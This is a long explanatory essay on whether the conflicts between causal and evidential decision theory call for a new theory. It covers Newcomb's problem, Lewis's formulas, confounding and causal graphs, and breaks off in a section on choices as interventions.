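# Do the conflicts between causal and evidential decision theory call for a new general theory?

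## What do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Most philosophers and economists who work on it agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility, but since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about what this means. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects and ignore what the act merely indicates. The two theories recommend the same act in most choices but opposite acts in a few, the best known being Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor. Some philosophers take the conflict as a sign that we need a broader theory than either. Others think the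 conflict will go away once someone describes the cases properly.

### Expected utility and dominance

To calculate an act's expected utility, which is a weighted average, the agent gives each possible outcome a number (its utility) for how much she prefers it to the alternatives, multiplies each number by the probability that the act will lead to that outcome, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility this way, and neither causal nor evidential decision theorists reject the definition. They disagree about what "the probability that the act will lead to that outcome" means.

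The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she will pass or fail, so she had better not study. She is relying on dominance, the principle that one should choose one act over another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Her conclusion is absurd because studying raises her chance of passing. Dominance is a safe guide only where the states are independent of the acts.

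One repair is to let the probabilities of the states vary with the act. The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns numbers to the student's case. Passing has a utility of 5 if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, while failing has a utility of −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

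But "independent" has at least two relevant senses. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if the agent's confidence in the state stays the same when she supposes that she performs the act. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Passing the exam depends on the student's act in both senses, so that case does not separate the theories. In other cases, the two senses give different answers. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss, though the first toss has no influence on the second. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility formula becomes EDT if the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and CDT if they must be causally independent.

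### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case whose answer depends on that choice. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor with a good record has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and wants only money.

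| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so dominance favours taking both, if it applies. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle said that it does not apply, because the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of the choice. People have never agreed on which choice is right. Nozick remarked that they "divide almost evenly", and Slate reports that readers who wrote to Martin Gardner, the magazine's columnist, favoured one box by 5 to 2.

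Drawing the table differently removes the dominance. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, relabel the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box now pays a million in the first column and nothing in the second, while taking two pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither choice is better in both columns. A causal theorist has a reason to prefer the original columns. The predictor has already made the prediction, so the agent cannot affect what is in the box, but she does affect whether the predictor is correct. This reason assumes that causal independence is the kind that matters.

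Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, in the sense that the agent is 90% confident of a correct prediction whichever act she performs. EDT weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

By that calculation, taking one box is much better. CDT instead uses the agent's unconditional confidence, p, that the million is there, since nothing she does now can change whether it is. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes whether the agent is nearly sure that the opaque box is full or nearly sure that it is empty.

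The two theories' advice diverges once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Let a be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both acts. Under EDT, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal when 2,000,000a = 1,001,000, which gives a = 0.5005, so EDT favours one box when the accuracy is above 50.05%. More generally, EDT favours one box whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than a thousandth, the ratio of the sure $1,000 to the million.

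The word "accurate" is ambiguous here. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that a predictor may count as 90% accurate because 90% of the people it expected to take one box did so. That is the probability of the act given the prediction, but EDT uses the probability of the prediction given the act. Suppose a predictor's predictions of either kind come true nine times in ten, but it expects only one person in 10,000 to take one box. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the million is there is then about 0.0009 for those who take one box and 0.00001 for those who take both. By EDT, taking one box is worth about $899 and taking both about $1,011, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. The standard problem stipulates the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

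Each side has an argument that looks decisive from its own point of view. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents a case for taking both boxes in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows what fully informed advice would be before receiving any, and EDT recommends acting against it. In a related exercise in the same chapter, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. EDT recommends paying. Once the agent has seen the contents, her choice gives no further evidence about them, so EDT itself favours both boxes, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. With the chapter's 95% predictor, refusing to pay is worth about £51,000 and paying about £850,000. Many find it perverse to spend £100,000 to stay ignorant. One-boxers reply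 that people who reason as they do mostly leave with the million, but the force of this argument from winnings is disputed.

The two theories can also disagree in cases without boxes or a predictor. Suppose the police question two prisoners separately, and each cares only about her own sentence. If both confess, they serve five years each; if both stay silent, they serve one year each; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. One prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will choose whatever she chooses. EDT recommends silence, because by its calculation her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. CDT recommends confession, because confessing shortens her sentence by three years if her partner confesses and by one year if her partner does not. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer would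 give a medical example with the same structure.

### From Jeffrey to the causal theories

In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, each state of the world had the same probability whichever act the agent was considering. This framework can handle the student's exam only if someone first finds states that are independent of her acts. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removed that requirement by using probabilities conditional on acts. Philosophers now call this theory EDT. It also used no concept of cause. According to Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, Jeffrey long held that decision theory should need no explicitly causal notions. This approach is attractive because conditional probability can be defined in one line, while philosophers don't agree on how to define causal influence.

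Nozick's paper appeared four years later. *Preface to this edition* (2016), which introduces a reissue of Ellery Eells's work on the subject, describes the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance, and reports that Jeffrey thought the causal answer was right. Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, therefore spent years trying to make it recommend two-boxing, mainly by considering what an agent learns about herself as she deliberates.

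Others changed the formula for expected utility. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state conditional on an act with the probability of the conditional statement "if I were to do A, S would obtain". These probabilities can differ. In Newcomb's problem, given that the agent takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw one box. But the statement "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen one box" is exactly as probable as the predictor's having foreseen one box, because her choice cannot affect the prediction. The same is true of the matching statement about taking both. With these probabilities as weights, expected utility agrees with dominance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in a paper published in 1978, which distinguished an act's value, V, from its utility, U. V is computed from conditional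 probabilities and measures how welcome the news of the act would be. U is computed from the probabilities of conditionals and measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

Conditionals raise a problem of their own. If nobody flips a coin, perhaps it is true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals need not sum to one. Brian Skyrms avoided this problem by not using conditionals. He divided the factors that affect the outcome into those the agent may influence and those she may not, computed an ordinary conditional expectation for each possible setting of the factors outside her influence, and averaged the results using her unconditional probabilities for those settings. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, gave a theory of the same form and argued that the causal theorists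 shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis.

Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory, the fourth being Howard Sobel's, which uses conditional chances. He agrees that they are alike in spirit but thinks their differences are philosophically significant. Wlodek Rabinowicz thought so too, and wrote to Lewis to say he was too ecumenical. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, describes a kind of case in which Lewis's and Sobel's versions disagree. An agent is certain that an act would start a process with a one-half chance of a good result, but has a hunch that the result will come if she acts. Lewis's formula gives weight to the hunch and Sobel's does not. Such cases are odd, and Lewis thought them more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. All four versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so Lewis's can represent them all.

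### Two formulas with one difference

Lewis's central notion is the dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true. Her choice does not affect which one, and she usually does not know which. Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. According to one, she would get $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box and $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. According to the other, she would get nothing by taking only the opaque box and $1,000 by taking both.

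Write C for the agent's credence, her degree of belief, and K for a dependency hypothesis. V(A and K) is the value she expects if she performs A and K is true. EDT's value for an act does not change with the way one carves up the possibilities, provided that conditional probabilities serve as the weights, so a theorist may carve them up by dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = sum over K of C(K given A) × V(A and K)

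Lewis's causal utility is:

U(A) = sum over K of C(K) × V(A and K)

EDT recommends the act with the highest V, and CDT recommends the act with the highest U. Both use the same outcomes, the same values for those outcomes and the same beliefs of the agent. The terms V(A and K) are also the same, because once K is given, the act provides no further evidence about which K holds. The theories differ only in how they weight each K. EDT uses the agent's credence in K conditional on her performing the act, while CDT uses her unconditional credence in K.

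If an agent facing the 90%-accurate predictor thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, her credence that the box is full is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| | Weight on "full" | Weight on "empty" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box by EDT | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes by EDT | 0.1 | 0.9 | $101,000 |
| One box by CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes by CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 | $501,000 |

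If she is instead 99% sure that she will take both boxes, her credence that the opaque box is full drops to 0.108, and the causal expected values drop to $108,000 for taking one box and $109,000 for taking both. These values depend on how likely she thinks she is to take both, but the difference between them is always $1,000.

The weights are equal when C(K given A) = C(K) for every K, that is, when the act is no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. The exam example shows that this condition is easy to meet. Suppose the student gives credence 0.2 to "I would pass either way", 0.7 to "I would pass only if I studied" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way", and choosing to study gives her no evidence about which is true. Studying then has a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 0.2 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.6. These causal values match the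 evidential values calculated earlier. Her dominance argument failed because passing depends causally on studying, and both formulas account for this dependence because the hypotheses include it. If she thought that studying was mainly a habit of people who would pass anyway, the weights would differ. *Lecture 3* gives a parallel condition for Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas, which agree if the acts are probabilistically independent of the states and each combination of act and state determines a single outcome.

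The two theories can weight outcomes differently and still recommend the same act. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 50.03% accurate, the agent's choice is slight evidence about what is in the opaque box. But EDT values taking one box at $500,300 and taking both at $500,700, so it recommends taking both, as CDT does. The theories conflict only when the evidence an act provides of a good outcome outweighs the causal advantage of the alternative.

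At the other extreme, an agent who is certain that the predictor is never wrong gives zero credence to taking one box and finding it empty, so V(A and K) is undefined for that combination. If she also gives some credence to the box's being empty, U(one box) has no value. Lewis avoided this problem by assuming that agents are never absolutely certain that such a combination is false. Some writers think that one-boxing is plainly right when prediction is perfect, because the choice is then between a million and a thousand. Sobel denied that perfect reliability changes anything, since the agent would still have done better by taking both boxes.

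Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the two theories have the same epistemic setup. A causal theorist grants that taking one box is strong evidence that it contains a million, and an evidential theorist grants that taking one box does not cause the million to be there. Opening the box would not show either of them to be wrong. They disagree about whether an agent should count it in an act's favour that the act is evidence of good things she cannot influence. Lewis thought she should not and called doing so an irrational way of "managing the news", but a committed one-boxer would see this as restating the disagreement.

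### Three claims under one question

To ask whether these conflicts call for a new general theory is to run together three claims that need different support.

The first is that better modelling removes the conflict. Someone who holds this must show that, in each supposed conflict, a correct description of the agent's situation makes the weights in the two formulas equal, or close enough that the theories give the same advice. She also needs a reason for her corrections other than wanting the causal answer, because anyone can make the theories agree by stipulating different credences. And the corrections must work for every agent the theory is meant for. Rabinowicz recalls Lewis's view that decision theory should advise people on the basis of the beliefs and desires they have, rational or not, and so cannot require full self-knowledge. Corrections that work only for agents with full self-knowledge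 would leave the theories in conflict over everyone else. Huttegger defends a partial version, on which the theories agree more widely than philosophers had supposed once the model includes deliberation, but still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

In the weakest sense, a common formula already covers both theories, since Lewis's two equations become one if we write "weight on K" for the term that differs. Joyce (1999) proves something much stronger in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences, and in Joyce's case her comparative beliefs too, meet certain conditions, then some assignment of probabilities and utilities represents them. Joyce's theorem takes probability and preference under a supposition as basic, and yields EDT or CDT depending on the kind of supposition.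 He concludes that the theories share an account of value and differ over the epistemic perspective from which to evaluate acts. But a formula with an open term doesn't determine whether to take one box or two. Anyone who offers it as the missing general theory also has to say how to fill in the term in a given case, or explain why nothing could settle how to fill it in.

The boldest claim is that decision theory needs a rival theory whose advice differs from that of both EDT and CDT in some cases. Its defenders must produce cases where the existing theories give wrong advice, give grounds for calling it wrong that do not presuppose the new theory, and state the new theory exactly enough for others to apply it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues in this way for functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure had one output or another. The paper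 objects that CDT's dependency hypotheses are systematically impoverished. This objection is about what belongs in K, so the paper's case also depends on whether a causal theorist could enrich K without changing the formula for U.

None of the three claims settles the other two. If better modelling removed the conflict between EDT and CDT in every Newcomb case, that conflict would no longer be a reason to want a rival theory, but some other case might still show that both theories are mistaken. And a philosopher can accept Joyce's whole proof without learning from it whether to take the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

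## Is the disagreement only the statistical problem of confounding?

Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers will get cancer more often than non-smokers, and a statistician can explain why without mentioning decision theory. The gene is a confounder, a common cause that makes smoking and cancer correlate although neither affects the other. Anyone who gives up smoking because of the correlation has mistaken it for a causal effect. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) calls a case of this kind a standard example of confounding. If confounding is the whole problem, EDT and CDT are not rival accounts of rational choice. On this view, EDT gives bad advice only when someone puts an uncorrected correlation into its formula, and an evidential theorist who corrects it by known statistical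 methods will agree with CDT.

Like any attempt to remove the conflict by changing how the problem is modeled, this one must justify its corrections by something other than the fact that they give the causal answer. It must also work in Newcomb's problem.

### Correlations and effective strategies

*Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) begins with a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The company admitted that owning one of its policies would not make Cartwright live longer, but said that its policyholders live longer, on average, than the customers of commercial insurers. Presumably college teachers live longer than most people, whoever insures them. Buying a policy is therefore not an effective way to live longer, although the correlation is real. According to EDT, however, a teacher who wanted a long life would have a reason to buy one if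 she used the company's averages as her conditional probabilities.

Cartwright concluded that we cannot do without causal laws. According to the Diversity Reading List's entry on the paper, she argued that a cause raises the probability of its effect only in situations that are alike in the effect's other causes, and that this condition has to be part of what we mean by an effective strategy. She needed the condition because of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) gives an example with 850 patients, two treatments and two groups. The table shows how many patients had a good outcome.

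| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Group 2 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

Treatment B has a better record than treatment A in each group but a worse record overall. Patients in group 2 mostly do well on either treatment, and most of them received A.

Which treatment a doctor should give depends on what the groups are. If group 2 consists of people who were less ill to begin with, and their doctors preferred A for that reason, the overall figures make A look better than it is, and the doctor should choose B. But suppose the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and A works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing patients within each group would then ignore a benefit of A, so the doctor should use the overall figures and choose A. The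 850 records are the same in both cases, so the doctor cannot work out from them alone whether to correct for the group. An evidential theorist who wants to correct her correlations therefore needs causal information to know which corrections to make.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph represents that information. It is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each arrow stands for direct causal influence and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents. In the smoking gene case, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. There is no arrow from smoking to cancer. The graph implies that one can compute the probability of any combination of values by multiplying the probability of each variable given its parents:

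P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

The gene therefore screens off smoking from cancer. Once we know whether someone has the gene, we learn nothing more about her risk by finding out whether she smokes.

It is a mistake to hold fixed every variable one can measure, because doing so can create correlations as well as remove them. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (Lemberger and Oblin, 2020) sets out when each happens. Holding M fixed removes the correlation that M produces between X and Y if M is their common cause or lies on a causal chain between them. If M is a common effect of X and Y, holding it fixed can make them correlated even though they were independent before. Rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but someone who sees a wet lawn and learns that it has not rained should become more confident that the sprinkler was on.

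The do-operator, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents setting a variable from outside. To compute the effect of do(smoking), we delete the arrows into smoking, fix its value, and leave the rest of the graph alone. The factor P(smoking | gene) drops out of the product and the other two factors stay as they were. For an act a, an outcome y and the act's parents z, the result is the adjustment formula:

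P(y | do(a)) = sum over z of P(z) × P(y | a, z)

The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form:

P(y | a) = sum over z of P(z | a) × P(y | a, z)

Only the weights on z differ. In the first medical story, the group is a parent of the treatment, and after adjustment 43.8% of patients have a good outcome under do(A) and 63.6% under do(B). In the second story, the treatment has no parents, so no adjustment is needed, and the figures are 55.6% and 54%, as in the bottom row of the table. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) states explicitly that the do-operator is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph.

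### The smoking gene case

Suppose half of the population carry the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 30% get cancer. Of the others, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. In a typical thousand people, the cancer cases are distributed like this:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Others | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Everyone | 125 of 500 (25%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

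Smokers get cancer two and a half times as often as non-smokers. An intervention that made everyone smoke would produce a cancer rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. An intervention that stopped everyone from smoking would produce the same rate, because neither intervention changes who has the gene.

Now give smoking a utility of +1 and cancer a utility of −10. Using the rates among smokers and non-smokers as the agent's conditional probabilities:

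Smoking: 1 − 10 × 0.25 = −1.5

Not smoking: −10 × 0.10 = −1

Using the rates under intervention:

Smoking: 1 − 10 × 0.175 = −0.75

Not smoking: −10 × 0.175 = −1.75

So the advice reverses. EDT with the uncorrected rates recommends not smoking, and CDT recommends smoking.

Sjölander proposes scoring each theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to adopt it. He proves that CDT never scores lower than EDT if the agents have correct models of their population and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. In the smoking case, a population that abstains averages −1.75 and a population that smokes averages −0.75. EDT's value of −1 for abstaining is the average for people who abstain now, most of whom lack the gene, and no policy of abstinence could raise the whole population's average to that level.

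Sjölander also observes that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, each person's theory and beliefs would determine whether she smokes. He assumes that the gene affects neither, so it would no longer influence who smokes. The correlation therefore depends on people who choose in some other way. This strengthens the statistical diagnosis considerably, because a woman who decides by calculating expected utilities has good reason to doubt that the rates among people who smoke out of craving or habit apply to her.

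But the adjustment itself does not give an evidential theorist that reason. If the agent knows whether she has the gene, she doesn't need to adjust anything. EDT values smoking at −2 and abstaining at −3 for a known carrier, and at 0.5 and −0.5 for a known non-carrier, so it recommends smoking to both. If she doesn't know, EDT weights the two possibilities by their probabilities given her act, and her probability of having the gene is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. The adjustment formula weights the possibilities equally whether or not she smokes. Adjusting therefore means replacing P(gene | act) with P(gene), the same replacement that turns Lewis's evidential formula into his causal one.

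A statistician has good reason to make the replacement, because she wants to know what an intervention would do. But an evidential theorist wants to know what to expect given that she smokes. She can reach the same number only if she has grounds to think that her own smoking would be no evidence about her genes. As Ellery Eells argued, awareness of a craving might supply such grounds, if it already gave her all the evidence about her genes that smoking would. Without some argument of that sort, telling her to control for the gene is telling her to follow CDT.

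### Bayes' rule in place of the do-calculus

Pearl held that ordinary probability theory cannot express even the simple fact that mud does not cause rain. He added rules for working out the effects of interventions, called the do-calculus, which convert expressions containing "do" into ordinary probabilities of observed variables where the graph allows it. If he is right, someone who uses only conditional probabilities cannot even state the correction. Lattimore and Rohde dispute this, showing how to obtain the do-calculus's answers from Bayes' rule by using one probabilistic model for the system both before and after the intervention.

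They begin with a causal graph of the people already observed and give each variable a parameter that describes how that variable depends on its parents. In the smoking case, these parameters are the proportion of carriers, the smoking rates of carriers and non-carriers, and the cancer rates of carriers and non-carriers. They then redraw the graph for a system in which someone sets the act from outside, deleting the arrows into the act and renaming the variables to keep the two systems apart. They connect every parameter except the act's to both copies of its variable, so the two systems share the proportion of carriers and the cancer rates but not the smoking rates. This expresses the assumption that an intervention changes only how the act comes about.

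After that, the inference is ordinary Bayesian updating. Write θ for the parameters, t* for the act as set from outside, and v* for the other variables in the new system:

P(v* | data, t*) = ∫ P(θ | data) × P(v* | θ, t*) dθ

The observed people provide information about the parameters, which in turn provide information about the new system. With uniform priors and data from the thousand people in the table, the predicted cancer rate is 17.6% whether the intervention imposes smoking or prevents it. The do-calculus gives 17.5%, and the difference shrinks as the data grow. For the 850 patients, Lattimore and Rohde compute 43.9% and 63.0% in the story where the groups existed before treatment, and 55.5% and 53.9% in the story where the treatment changes the groups. Like Pearl's method, theirs gives opposite recommendations in the two stories.

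This construction still requires causal knowledge as well as probabilities, because it starts from a causal graph. In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) describe the construction's advantage as mostly conceptual, because it lets Bayesian statisticians state causal assumptions in a framework they already use. They also explain that two correlated variables fit a probabilistic graph equally well whichever way the arrow points. If the arrow is causal, its direction changes the graph's predictions about the effects of an intervention.

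More data cannot always make up for missing causal information. Suppose nobody has measured the gene, and we know only that half the population smoke and that 25% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. We then don't know how many of the present non-smokers would get cancer if they smoked. Without further assumptions, the cancer rate under universal smoking could be anywhere from 12.5%, if none of them would, to 62.5%, if all of them would. Lattimore and Rohde analyse this kind of case and find that the data identify one quantity while the causal question depends on another. A Bayesian can still give an answer, but it will depend on her prior beliefs about how the two quantities are related, and more observations of the same kind will not correct those beliefs, however many she collects.

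The statistician Philip Dawid uses a single copy of the graph. Lattimore and Rohde call his augmented graphs related to their construction but distinct from it. An augmented graph includes an indicator for the regime, which is how the act comes about. In the smoking case, the indicator could take the values "left to choose", "made to smoke" and "prevented from smoking". Its only arrow leads to smoking. The absence of other arrows from it encodes the causal assumptions as statements of independence: the proportion of carriers is the same in every regime, and so is the cancer rate among people with the same genes. One can then write both cancer rates as conditional probabilities, 25% given smoking in the "left to choose" regime and 17.5% given smoking in the "made to smoke" regime.

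Neither Lattimore and Rohde's model nor Dawid's determines which regime an agent's own choice belongs to. If she is deciding whether to smoke, she may regard herself as person 1,001 in the observed population, in which case Bayes' rule gives her a cancer risk of about 25% if she smokes and 10% if she doesn't. Or she may regard her decision as setting her act from outside, and then her risk is 17.5% either way. Both pairs of figures come from one coherent probability model, and EDT's formula can use either. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, whose proposal Wolfgang Schwarz discusses, suggested that evidential and causal theorists disagree only about which regime the choice belongs to.

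### When doing nothing is best

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, grants that an evidential theorist can handle the smoking gene by holding the confounder fixed. He argues that she will still go wrong in ordinary cases that have no confounder to hold fixed. Suppose your computer works well but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairing computers and there is no repair shop nearby. Obviously you should leave it alone. Vassend thinks we reach this conclusion from two claims, often without any precise probabilities:

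1. Leaving the computer alone does not change the probability that it will work.
2. Tinkering with it lowers that probability.

He illustrates the structure with a machine that has a background condition U and a component X. The machine works only if they match, and X normally follows U. If U has two equally likely states and X matches it 90% of the time, the machine works 90% of the time when left alone. Forcing X into either state cuts it off from U, so the machine then works only half the time. CDT with the do-operator gives both results, because leaving the machine alone leaves its graph and probabilities unchanged.

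He argues that they cannot both be true on EDT. Your unconditional probability that the machine will work is an average of its probabilities given each thing you might do, weighted by how likely you are to do it. If the probabilities given the alternatives are all lower than the probability given "leave it alone", the average must be lower too, so the two cannot be equal. Vassend assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's own acts would fit the agent's other opinions, not that the agent actually has such probabilities.

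The proof has a gap, because it works only if the assignment gives tinkering a positive probability. Someone who is certain that she will leave the machine alone can accept both claims, because the lower figures then have no weight in the average. Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic, so on his approach she can still have probabilities conditional on an act she is certain not to perform. But most people who are still deciding are not certain what they will do, and the result holds for them.

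An evidential theorist can give up the claim that leaving the machine alone makes no difference to the probability that it will work, and say that leaving it alone raises that probability. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that you will leave the machine alone and a 10% chance that you will force X into each of its two states. Your unconditional probability that the machine will work is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The probability is 0.9 conditional on leaving it alone and 0.5 conditional on interfering, so EDT correctly recommends leaving it alone.

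Vassend sees a drawback in this reply. If your computer has frozen about once every three weeks, you would naturally be about two-thirds confident that it will get through next week without freezing. On EDT your confidence also depends on how likely you think you are to tinker with it, and he finds it strange that you should need a view about your own future acts before you can have one about your computer. This doesn't seem very damaging. The computer's record comes from weeks in which you left it alone, so it supports two-thirds as the probability that the computer will get through the week if you leave it alone again. If there is a fair chance that you will tinker with it, your overall confidence should be lower.

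Vassend has a better argument about where the probabilities for tinkering come from. While nobody interferes with the machine, it works 90% of the time, whichever state X is in. If you treated forcing X into a state as the same as finding it there, you would expect 90% success from interfering too. To get 50%, you have to know that forcing X disconnects it from U. An evidential theorist can include this by adding her act to the graph as a variable with an arrow into X, and then conditioning on the act. Vassend agrees that this gives the correct ranking. He objects that she got her conditional probabilities by comparing two distributions, one for the undisturbed machine and one for the machine when she acts on it, and that the difference between them is causal.

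Several reviewers and commentators told Vassend that this is no objection, since EDT tells an agent what to do with her conditional probabilities, not where to get them. He replies that if evidential theorists may get them from anywhere, the two theories will no longer differ. Evidential theorists could stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking is 17.5% and reach every causal verdict without discussing genes or cravings. He adds that evidential theorists historically wanted to keep causal notions out of decision theory because they found causation metaphysically suspect.

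Vassend is right that EDT needs some restriction on its probabilities, but the restriction need not exclude causal knowledge. An evidential theorist can require that an agent's conditional probabilities fit her total evidence, including her evidence about causes. If she knows that forcing X disconnects it from U, she has evidence for the figure of 50%, but adopting 17.5% for cancer because CDT would use that number does not give her evidence for it. This version of EDT no longer tries to do without causal beliefs, but it still tells the agent to maximise conditional expected value, and it still conflicts with CDT whenever her total evidence leaves her act correlated with something it cannot affect.

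### The same graph in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem seems to be such a case. Its simplest causal graph has the same shape as that of the smoking gene. The agent's state when the predictor examined her influences both the prediction and her choice, and no arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. If we adjust for that state, the probability of the million is the same whichever choice we impose, so taking both boxes is better. A one-boxer could accept every step and still take one box. She knows that the predictor relied on something about her that also influences her choice, so she hasn't overlooked the confounder.

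In the smoking case, an agent might have further information that makes the population's rates irrelevant to her. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defines Newcomb's problem to exclude such information. It requires the accuracy that a participant should expect of the predictor in her own case to equal, or nearly equal, the accuracy that an outside observer would measure. This must hold whatever else she knows, including her opinion of her decision theory course and any first inclination she notices towards one box. If this condition holds, her self-knowledge does not screen off her choice from the prediction.

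Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could ever be in that position. Neal quotes José Luis Bermúdez's challenge to describe fully a case in which she could, and to explain convincingly how she comes to have the conditional probabilities. Neal thinks he can meet the challenge with present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns, if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for the theories to conflict. He argues, against EDT, that one should take both boxes in these realistic cases. But if he is right that the cases are possible, a well-informed agent can face a conflict between the theories without having misread any data.

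A theorist who evaluates choices as interventions still has to decide what to intervene on. Sjölander applies his measure to Newcomb's problem and imagines setting people's decision theory, which might show in their eye movements or neural activity and so influence the prediction. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT does better than EDT only if adopting CDT raises the probability of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is a tenth of a percentage point with the usual prizes. EDT will therefore usually win if we intervene on the decision theory and the predictor can detect the change, whereas taking two boxes always wins by $1,000 if we intervene on the act. Both calculations use the do-operator on the same graph and deal correctly with the confounder.

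## Does it depend on whether a choice counts as an intervention?

Sjölander's two calculations use the same graph but give opposite advice, because one intervenes on the agent's decision theory and the other on her act. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. Both camps can accept the rule of maximising conditional expected utility, but they differ over whether to condition on an act or on an intervention that brings the act about. Someone who follows this rule will get the causal advice if she thinks choosing is a kind of intervention, and the evidential advice if she thinks it is not. If this is right, EDT and CDT are one theory of rational choice combined with two different beliefs about how choices come about, and their conflict gives us no reason to look for a new theory.

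### One rule and two verdicts

The argument assumes the Causal Markov Condition. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's parents, the variable is probabilistically independent of everything else in the graph except its effects. The graph must include every common cause of the variables in it.

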